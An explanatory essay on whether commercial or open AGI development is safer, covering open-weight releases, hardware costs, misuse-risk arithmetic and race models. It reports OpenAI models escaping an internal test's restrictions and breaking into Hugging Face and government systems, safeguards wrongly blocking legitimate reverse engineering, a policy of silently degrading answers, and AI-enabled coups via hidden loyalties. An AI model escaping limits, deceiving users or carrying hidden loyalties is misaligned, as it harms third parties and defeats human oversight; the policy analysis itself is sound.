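# Commercial or open development of AGI: which is safer, and what hardware costs do to the choice

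## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it, so people disagree about how far off it is. The organisations working towards AGI also disagree about who should profit from it and who may have a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, sell access to their models and keep the strongest ones on machines they control. Several Chinese companies and a few publicly funded institutes let anyone download the models they build.

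People often describe the safety dispute between these camps as one between "commercial" and "open" AI. Many developers are both, so it is better to separate the claims involved and to word them so that evidence could count for or against them:

1. *The profit claim.* Development of advanced AI is less safe when the developer depends on profit than when a comparable developer does not.
2. *The openness claim.* Publishing an advanced model for download makes the world less safe than keeping the same model behind its developer's own service.
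3. *The hardware claim.* The price of AI hardware leaves control of advanced AI with a few owners, under an open licence as much as under a closed one.

Testing the profit claim properly would require two developers that differ only in how much they depend on revenue. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. That is a reason to expect them to spend too little on safety, but it applies to universities and defence ministries as well as companies, since none of them would bear all the damage from an AI-assisted epidemic. Better evidence for the claim would be a pattern of companies shortening tests or loosening rules when money was at stake, while developers without that pressure did not. When a company withholds a finished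 product at a loss, that is evidence against the claim.

The openness claim depends on *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. Closed models come with safeguards such as trained refusals, request filters, monitoring and account bans. If these stop hardly anyone determined to misuse a model, publishing it adds little risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that total risk may keep growing even when each release adds an acceptably small amount, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

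Someone who downloads a model avoids the cost of making it but still has to pay for the hardware to run it. Control over making models could therefore be concentrated while control over running them is widely spread, and open release would then achieve much of what its supporters want.

### A model from training to a user's question

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. *Training* produces the weights, and *inference* is running the finished model to get answers. The Swiss model Apertus is a good example of both because its makers published almost everything about it. Researchers at two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with public money on a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did it.

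The larger version has 70 billion weights, which hold no learned information before training starts. The team trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from openly available sources in more than 1,800 languages. At each point in a text, the model assigned a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusted the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable next time. This stage, called *pre-training*, produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions. In *post-training*, the team trained it further on sample requests with good answers, and then on preferences between answers. Developers commonly train models to refuse certain requests at this stage too. Learned refusals are therefore stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and anyone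 who can change the weights can change the refusals.

All of this takes *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. Most of it comes from *accelerators*, chips built for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The Apertus team ran up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at once. The main training run used around 6 million chip-hours, equal to almost 700 years on one chip. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with everything already set up could do the job in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, using about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the computing.

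That is a large project for universities but a small one by the standards of *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers pre-train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Apertus team does not claim to be competing with these developers. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in CSCS (2026) that the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI for others to build on.

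Suppose an official in the Canton of Ticino, which runs an in-house translation service on Apertus, submits a confidential document. The software splits the document into tokens and passes them through the weights, which no longer change. This calculation produces a probability for each possible next token of the translation. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the translation is complete. One request costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but every request costs something, and the weights have to stay in the machine's memory throughout. At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus model takes up about 140 gigabytes.

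The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus locally in its newsroom, so its staff can use the model without depending on anyone else's machine. CSCS offers the newer version 1.5 to Swiss academics as a hosted service, and could in principle log their questions or decline to answer them. Much of the argument over safeguards is about who can monitor or refuse requests in this way.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

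The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic automatically screens requests to Claude for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. The download does not include the developer's filters, and there is no account for the developer to shut.

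Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition says that *open-source AI* must give people four freedoms, which are to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot share may stay private if the description of it is complete.

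Ordinary usage is looser. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both open-weight and open-source. Moonshot itself is more careful, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, observes that it consistently calls its newest model "open weight". Some models fall between the two categories. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia releases much of the training data but not all of it. Bengio and colleagues lay out a seven-step scale. Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, is at the closed end. The next three steps let outsiders use a model through an app, then through their own software, then with permission to *fine-tune* it, which means to train it further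 on new examples. Downloadable weights come only at the fifth step.

The fifth step matters most for safety. Until then, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability can repair the model or withdraw it. Afterwards, hosting sites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. Published data and code help outsiders examine a model but don't affect whether anyone can recall it.

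### Why "commercial" and "open" are not opposites

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, gives away its model weights and is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. It took in 724 million yuan (about $106 million) in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026), and raised its prices by another 10% when it released GLM-5.1. Chang reported in the South China Morning Post that Z.ai's shares closed 32.8% higher when it launched its next model, GLM-5.2, which was to be openly released within the week. Openness may not explain all of that rise, since Washington had just ordered a suspension of top American models overseas.

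A company can release a model's weights and still charge for access, because most customers would rather rent a running model than run one themselves. Other companies can also download the weights and rent out the same model. Willison counted seven providers of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, most of them charging Moonshot's own price. Moonshot's licence gives it some control over this trade. A business that hosts models for others must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million in twelve months. An open company can also delay releasing weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

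So there are two separate questions, whether a developer works for profit and whether it publishes its weights, and they give four combinations.

| | Closed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), Anthropic (Claude) | Moonshot AI (Kimi K3), Z.ai (GLM-5.3): open-weight |
| Not commercial | Hypothetical: a secret project run by a government | Ai2 (OLMo), the Swiss Apertus project: open-source |

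The noncommercial developers in the lower row are weak at the frontier. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Its chief executive left to work on AI at the largest scale, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 has kept publishing, and released a new open training system, Olmo-core 3, in October 2026. But part of its money for open models comes from a $152 million programme that the US National Science Foundation funds jointly with Nvidia, so even this noncommercial developer depends partly on funding from a company that sells chips.

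Anyone who accepts both the profit claim and the openness claim seems to have an argument for filling the empty cell with a secret government project, which would neither seek profit nor publish weights. Such a project would also give very few people control of a powerful technology. Few on either side of the dispute want that, which suggests that "less safe" in the two claims covers more than one kind of harm.

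Developers can also occupy two cells or move between them. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and has since changed its structure. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

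### The harms at stake

- *Misuse by many users.* Somebody with access to a model uses it for fraud, a cyberattack or work on a weapon. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, has the term "bottom-up misuse" for this and connects it with openness: the more people have access to advanced AI, the likelier it is that one of them will do harm with it.
- *Misuse by those in control.* The leaders of a company, or the officials of a state, turn the system against other people. This is "top-down misuse", and narrow control raises the risk of it.
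- *Accidents with systems that act against instructions.* Here nobody need intend any harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got round the restrictions of an internal test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* adds that they also compromised systems under the control of the Australian and Canadian governments.
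- *Lasting concentration of power.* A small group, or in the extreme case a single AI, gains a lead that nobody can later undo and fixes its own values in place. Ordinary abuse of power can end with a court case or an election, and this could not. The textbook counts a monopoly over AI development among the factors that make the extreme case likelier.

Much of the public dispute weighs one of these harms against another. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. The same article cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute as saying that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Both could be right. Choosing between them requires a judgment that no test of a model will settle, about how much additional crime to accept for a given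 amount of protection against domination.

The risk of accidents supports arguments on both sides. A developer can switch off a misbehaving system if it holds the only copy, but nobody can switch off every copy once others have downloaded it. However, the systems that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a company that keeps its strongest models closed. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

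### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments and formal models show what follows if developers, users and rivals behave in a certain way. They help identify which assumption a conclusion depends on most, but they don't establish whether that assumption is true. Comparisons of open and closed models on standard tasks show how long open models take to match a closed model's new ability, currently a matter of months, but not what people do with the ability afterwards.

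In a controlled test, researchers try to get something dangerous out of a model, or give people a harmful task with and without its help. This can show that a safeguard fails, or that the model makes the task easier under test conditions, but it cannot show how many people would attempt the task. Evaluating the openness claim also requires running the same test on closed models and existing tools, because the result doesn't measure marginal risk without that comparison.

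Records of real incidents prove that a harm can happen, but counting them can mislead. Anthropic could disclose that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development because it monitors its own service. No company can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. If closed models have more recorded misuse cases than open ones, the difference might therefore be due entirely to monitoring.

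The histories of individual companies are the most direct evidence on the profit claim. They can show what a company promised, what it then did and how much money was at stake. But there are few such companies, and there is no noncommercial developer at the frontier to compare them with. When a company breaks a promise, the cause may be profit, or it may be rivalry, which could influence a government laboratory just as strongly.

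The hardware claim has the firmest numbers behind it. Counts of who owns accelerators, and calculations of what it costs to train and run a model, show what each party is able to do, but not how the owners will use that position or whether prices will fall fast enough to change it. Public statements are evidence of what people want, and laws set out what they must do. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the big laboratories' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. A party with a commercial interest may still be right, so pointing out the interest does not refute the argument.

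Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that fall short of AGI, so applying it to AGI requires inference, and some inferences are stronger than others. Nobody can recall published weights, and this will be as true of AGI as it is of Apertus. A newsroom can run a useful open model, but this is much weaker evidence about who could run an AGI, which may need far more compute. Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

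## Arguments for and against releasing powerful AI openly

### Many AIs in many hands

The public argument over open release took shape with OpenAI's founding in December 2015. In its announcement, OpenAI (2015) called AI "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quotes the sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". OpenAI's copy now lacks the word "safely". With that word, the founders were promising to distribute AI only as widely as was safe, and people have argued ever since about how widely that is.

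*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whether a villain, a "Dr. Evil", could use their work too. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good and act together, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, since nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

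Ordinary users' AIs can defend against a villain's AI only if they are about as capable, their users can control them, and defending is roughly as easy as attacking.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubted that capabilities would stay level or that anyone would have the AIs under control. He asked the reader to imagine two developers, Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they are otherwise equal, Dr. Amoral wins because he skips the tests. The hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it on his supercomputer while she is still testing, so the least careful developer determines how soon the AI is used.

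How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves. If AI takes years to pass from below human ability to above it, many developers will have systems of similar strength and time to correct them. The main worry is then who controls the systems, and Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes most sense in that case. In a "hard takeoff", this takes weeks, so a balance among many AIs has no time to form, and developers learn little about the strong system from testing the weak one. Alexander thought a hard takeoff plausible partly because evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the second jump came from people accumulating knowledge with brains that hardly changed.

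Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the essay in January 2016 and warned him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the emails, which became public through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the essay's argument for Musk without disputing it. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) cited this exchange as proof that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. But weeks before the exchange, Altman had told Levy that an AI surpassing human intelligence would be "open source and useable by everyone", so the public case for openness went further than the private plan.

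Alexander has also changed his position since then, and calls himself neutral about open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In OpenAI's early days, he says, he did not know how much compute would matter. He had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could run a frontier laboratory. As things turned out, people who download a model can use it and fine-tune it, but they cannot build its successor without a large data centre. Dr. Amoral therefore needs far more than a download, which weakens the argument about the most careless developer much more than the argument about the most careless user.

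### Bostrom on what to share, and when

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first long academic treatment of the question, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which the journal *Global Policy* published in revised form in 2017. The paper divides openness into parts that a developer can decide on separately. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, made the same division and reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about how much to share. Bostrom's assessments are roughly as follows.

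| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Code and science | Techniques spread; one group is less likely to monopolise AI | A closer race, with less room to pause |
| Data | Much as for code | As for code, plus users' privacy |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can find errors and contribute | May reveal other technical details |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | May make rivals race harder |
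| Goals and governance | Trust; support for projects with widely acceptable aims | Little |

Bostrom favoured nearly all openness in the short run. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop others from using it, so publishing spreads existing techniques at almost no cost. Over a period long enough for new research, openness also affects incentives. A company has less reason to pay for research if it cannot keep the resulting ideas to itself, but it may still profit from being first, selling support, or attracting researchers who want to publish. Bostrom could not say whether forcing everyone to be open would speed progress up or slow it down. He thought that one developer choosing openness would probably speed it up, and that this would do more good than harm in the near term.

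His long-run worries concern the *control problem*, which is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the *political problem*, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer a year ahead of everyone could wait and still be ahead, but a developer one month ahead would lose the lead. With many rivals close behind, at least one is likely to go ahead without the safeguard. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Openness brings rivals closer together by giving them all the same algorithms, and others have studied the resulting danger in formal models of a race.

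Bostrom also replies to Altman that many AIs will not check one another if they are copies of one template with the same flaw, and that openness makes this more likely because laboratories reuse each other's code. Even a variety of AIs might not protect people, he argues, since competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Downloadable weights can spread the same flaw widely, because a thousand companies running Kimi K3 are all running the same weights.

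Bostrom's analysis of the political problem leads to hardware. Suppose that building an AGI takes five key ideas, and that a researcher working alone has a 10% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Twenty researchers working together in secret have a 1 − 0.9²⁰ chance of finding any given idea, about 88%, and a 0.88⁵ chance of finding all five, about 52%. If four of the ideas are already public, the lone researcher's chance rises to 10% and the team's to 88%. Secrecy gives the team an advantage of about 52,000 to 1, and openness reduces it to about 9 to 1. The numbers are invented, but the example has the same structure as Bostrom's toy model. It suggests that openness favours small groups when only one idea is missing.

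If computing power is the scarce input to AGI, openness favours whoever owns the machines, because ideas no longer give anyone an edge. Bostrom did not know which input would be scarce, but he thought a hardware shortage might be acceptable because computing power was fairly widely distributed and would at least give existing governments, elites and ordinary people influence in proportion to their resources. OpenAI reports that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of compute a year. If that is right, publishing the science shifts influence towards the owners of data centres.

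Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, the plan in Sutskever's email. The plan is attractive because most of what a developer publishes early will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed to staying open, so its early openness should not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly.

His analysis mostly concerns laboratories that publish their research as they produce it. Companies that release open weights today often publish a finished model that is behind the frontier, which does not let its users catch up with the leading developer. His point about pausing therefore applies more strongly to published methods than to published weights.

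### The most reckless user

The risk of misuse is an argument against open release even if developers are not racing each other. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is openly released, and if enough people use it, one of them may be willing and able to do something terrible with it.

Suppose that N people have the model and that each of them, independently, has a probability p of causing a disaster with it. The chance that one particular user causes none is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

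1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten million users and a p of one in ten million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. For small p, this chance is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends on Np, the expected number of disasters. Having ten times as many users therefore raises the risk about as much as having users who are on average ten times as dangerous. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for any AI model, and other assumptions give very different results.

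| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, each with a 1 in 10 million chance | 63% | 1 |
| Defences stop each attempt with 90% probability, independently | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| One shared defence: 90% chance that it stops every attempt, 10% that it stops none | 6.3% | 0.1 |
| 10% chance that the model is dangerous at all, and then each user's chance is 1 in a million | 10% | 1 |
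| Only 10,000 users have enough hardware | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Those 10,000 are each 100 times likelier to cause a disaster | 9.5% | 0.1 |

The two kinds of defence give similar protection when attempts are few, but not when there are many. With ten times as many attempts, defences that have a separate 90% chance of stopping each one leave a 63% chance of disaster, because each extra attempt is another chance to get through. A defence that either works against everything or fails completely, such as a vaccine against a particular virus, leaves only about a 10% chance.

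Users' chances of causing a disaster are correlated, because whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a single fact about the model. In the fourth row, this correlation cuts the chance of any disaster from 63% to 10%, but the expected number is still 1, because ten disasters follow on average if the model can help. The expected number is the better guide for harms on the scale of a local cyberattack. If the first disaster would end civilisation, only the chance of at least one matters, so correlation lowers the risk.

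Hardware is the most important factor in this table, but the last row shows why it offers limited protection. States and well-funded criminals are overrepresented among the downloaders who can afford the machines, and other people can rent what they cannot buy.

The risk from an open release accumulates over time. If p is one in a billion per year, ten million users produce a 1% chance of disaster in the first year and an 18% chance over twenty years, and the developer cannot end the risk by withdrawing the model. Defences may improve in the meantime, which would lower p. The argument shows that a very small risk per person can add up to a large risk for everyone, but it does not establish whether p is one in ten million or one in a hundred billion.

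### What a release adds

Some users of a closed model get past its safeguards. In the first row of the table, if keeping the model behind its developer's service stopped four attempts in five, the chance of disaster would be 18%, and publishing the model would add 45 percentage points. If the safeguards stopped only one attempt in five, the chance would already be 55% with the model closed, and publishing it would add 8 points.

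Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure:

1. Specify the threat: who would use the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and ordinary tools such as web search.
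5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They found that earlier research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several common kinds of misuse. Researchers had often reached opposite conclusions because they examined different steps in assessing risk. Showing that a model can write a convincing phishing email helps describe the threat, but it doesn't show what the model adds, since criminals could already write convincing emails.

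A gang could use an open model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and then demand a ransom. Gangs already do this with scanning tools, hired specialists and closed models, while hospitals keep backups and software companies issue patches. An open model adds to the risk if it finds flaws that those tools miss or helps with requests that closed models would refuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on cybersecurity. Defenders with access to frontier models can use those months to find and fix flaws first, and after the open model is released they can run it on their own code. The biggest uncertainty is how many hospitals would install the patch in time.

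A biological example is a small group with some laboratory training that wants to make a virus spread more easily. Scientific papers already contain much of the relevant knowledge, but the work also takes materials and practical skill. Some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders, and health agencies watch for outbreaks. An open model adds risk if it can guide the group through the practical difficulties and a closed model would refuse to. The fifth step goes badly here because a new vaccine takes months at best to develop and then has to reach billions of people, while a software company can send a patch to every customer overnight. The last step is also worse than in the cyber case, because there have been too few serious attempts to give much idea of how often one would succeed.

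### Whether defence can keep up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, based his case on this difference in July 2026. According to The Decoder, he accepts that open models also strengthen defenders, but he sees a strong imbalance in biology, where a sufficiently capable model could help weaponise a virus quickly while defences would take years even in the best case. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source but raises a similar concern, that engineers can harden infrastructure as attacks improve while human bodies stay roughly as vulnerable as they are now. Bostrom used the same kind of example in 2016, a cheap engineered organism with no affordable defence, and concluded that the danger grows with the number of independent groups that have the technology.

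The Decoder also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competitors. Replies about the biology are more useful, and Alexander gives a good one in Astral Codex Ten. He points out that most bioterrorists are very bad at it. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small. Governments that ignore warnings tend to overreact to actual attacks, and he expects them to ban open weights long before anyone could wipe out a town.

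A ban at that point would leave every published model in circulation. Alexander's argument still holds if the models already published only double an attacker's effectiveness, and if the ban comes before anyone publishes one that multiplies it a thousandfold. It also requires somebody to attack between those two levels, and he concedes that bioterrorism may be too rare for that. If serious attempts happen once in ten years on average and AI takes three years to pass from the first level to the second, the chance of a warning attack in that time is only about 26%. Alexander answers that better tools would also encourage more attempts. If they tripled the rate, the chance would be about 59%. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show that his argument gets weaker the faster AI improves.

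Another reply is that countries can prepare for a biological attack before a vaccine exists. Governments can require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and cities can monitor sewage and improve ventilation, without knowing which virus to expect. These measures make an attack harder for everybody, including people who use closed models or no AI at all. But most of them require public works or regulation, which take years to put in place, while a company can publish a model in an afternoon. This supports Amodei's point about timing, even if defence could eventually catch up.

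Even if American models stay closed, a developer in another country can publish its own. Amodei says that a US ban on using Chinese open models would accomplish little, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He told critics that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Testing before release would address the biological risk better than a rule about licences, but it works only where governments enforce it.

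### A few controllers

The formula for reckless users also applies to rulers. If five people control all advanced AI and each has a 10% chance of using it against everyone else, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If each has an 18% chance, the total is 63%, the same as for ten million users each with a one in ten million chance. Whether a few controllers are safer than many users therefore depends on how much more likely each controller is to do something terrible, and on how much harm each could do.

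There are reasons to think the chance per person would be much higher. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, point out that anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. AI systems able to do their work would remove that obstacle. A leader could deploy systems that are openly loyal to him, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then rely on, or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post written for readers of the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how a small group might end up with sole control of the strongest systems without plotting to. Companies already have new AI abilities for perhaps three to nine months before they announce them. Fear of rivals and public backlash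 would make the leaders of an AGI project keep quiet for longer, until only a few dozen people were judging whether the most powerful systems were safe. Even well-meaning people in that position might use the AI to avoid being put on trial for earlier recklessness.

The post's writer used to oppose openness because it would intensify the race, but came to think that the rivals were racing about as hard as they could anyway. This answers only the part of Bostrom's objection that concerns openness about capabilities. The post still recommends keeping the weights away from terrorists.

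Other defenders of openness worry about less dramatic kinds of control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but Konwinski's main objection was that the company thought the decision was its to make. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can neither inspect nor adapt. Elizabeth Seger also worries about concentrated power, and an essay from the policy institute Chatham House treats central control as a fundamental risk that AI safety discussions have neglected.

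However, a downloaded model does not restrain someone who secretly holds a stronger one. Unless the published model helps people resist the five controllers, publishing last year's weights only adds the risk from ten million users to the risk from those five. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open model. If AI improves slowly, that lead is a modest advantage, and a government or rival company with open models could probably compete. In a hard takeoff, it could be decisive. Open weights are therefore a good check on power when progress is slow, as Altman's original argument required, but a poor one when progress is fast and a sudden seizure of power is most plausible. The number of copies also matters, because a group with a data centre can run a great many copies of its model at once, while a citizen with a graphics card may be unable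 to run even one.

Open weights are more useful against everyday dependence on suppliers. A company with its own copy of a model, even one that isn't the best in the world, keeps a working system when a supplier raises prices, changes the rules or shuts the account. Researchers can also search published weights for hidden loyalties, although there is no reliable way to find them yet. These are good reasons to publish useful models in general, but they have little bearing on whether to publish the first model that could help somebody start an epidemic.

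Several of these writers therefore look for ways to let more people oversee AI projects without releasing the weights. In the 2017 version of his paper, Bostrom recommends letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends that companies publish what their internal systems can do, explain publicly why they consider them safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. Many more people could then look for flaws, and it would be harder to seize power secretly. The same small group would still make the decisions, as the post admits. One commenter objected that informing the US president might only move the power into his hands, and that no existing institution could give humanity as a whole a real say.

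Konwinski wants a public research commons with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can do frontier research without joining one of a handful of companies. This goes further than supervision, because it would give independent researchers powerful systems of their own to study and build on. He puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories.

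## Arguments and models about profit and competition between developers

Even when outsiders supervise an AI project, the people who run it still make the decisions, and companies run the projects at the frontier. A company could choose less safety than the public would want even if everyone in it were honest and understood the risks.

### How profit can distort a decision

Suppose a company worth $200 billion can buy an extra round of tests for $1 billion. The tests would lower the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, and the accident would do $2 trillion of damage, mostly to people outside the company. On average the tests prevent $2 billion of damage, so the public should want them. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, even if a court makes it pay everything it has, so the tests are worth at most $200 million to them. These figures are invented,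 but the same problem arises whenever an accident could cost more than the company could pay.

A company also loses more by delaying if the first to finish gets customers and investment that the next one never wins back. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, allows for the possibility that one competitor "wins" and becomes a monopolist with immense profits. In a race like that, a company that spends three extra months on testing could lose the whole market, rather than the three months of sales it would normally lose.

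Investors can press for speed even where the law does not require it. Bostrom notes that American law gives the boards of ordinary companies considerable freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, and that public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose, have more. But investors can vote out directors, sue, or decline to put in more money. Bostrom lists exposure to activist investors and lawsuits as a drawback of taking an AI company public. He imagines such a company having to explain on an earnings call that it gave up billions of dollars because its models might be conscious. Giving up billions because a model might be dangerous could be just as hard to explain. Private investors may be more patient, but fewer of them can pay as the cost of staying at the frontier rises into the hundreds of billions.

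A company that earns more the longer people use its product has a reason to make the product hard to stop using. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on technology races, that Facebook knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content to protect a declining market share. They cite press coverage of a whistleblower's claims. An AI assistant that flattered its users or made them dependent on it could do similar harm, and a test for weapons knowledge would not detect this.

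In this account, Facebook acted out of fear of losing users to rivals, a different motive from greed. A greedy company with no rivals could test for another six months and still collect its profits afterwards, while a charity with rivals might feel unable to wait. If the charity believes the other developer is careless, it will think that losing the race leaves the world with the more dangerous AI, so it will see each month of testing as putting lives at risk. Turning every AI company into a nonprofit would address greed but would not by itself end the race.

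### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up to be first. It appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

In their model, each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

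Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so skill usually decides the race if µ is 10, while the team that takes the most risk usually wins if µ is 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows even its own capability. (A team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AGI is to build.) Let both choose *s* = 0.5. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those races its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, which costs it 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to move, and the chance of disaster is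 50%. In general, the teams settle on

*s* = µ/(*en*),

or on 1 if that is smaller, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

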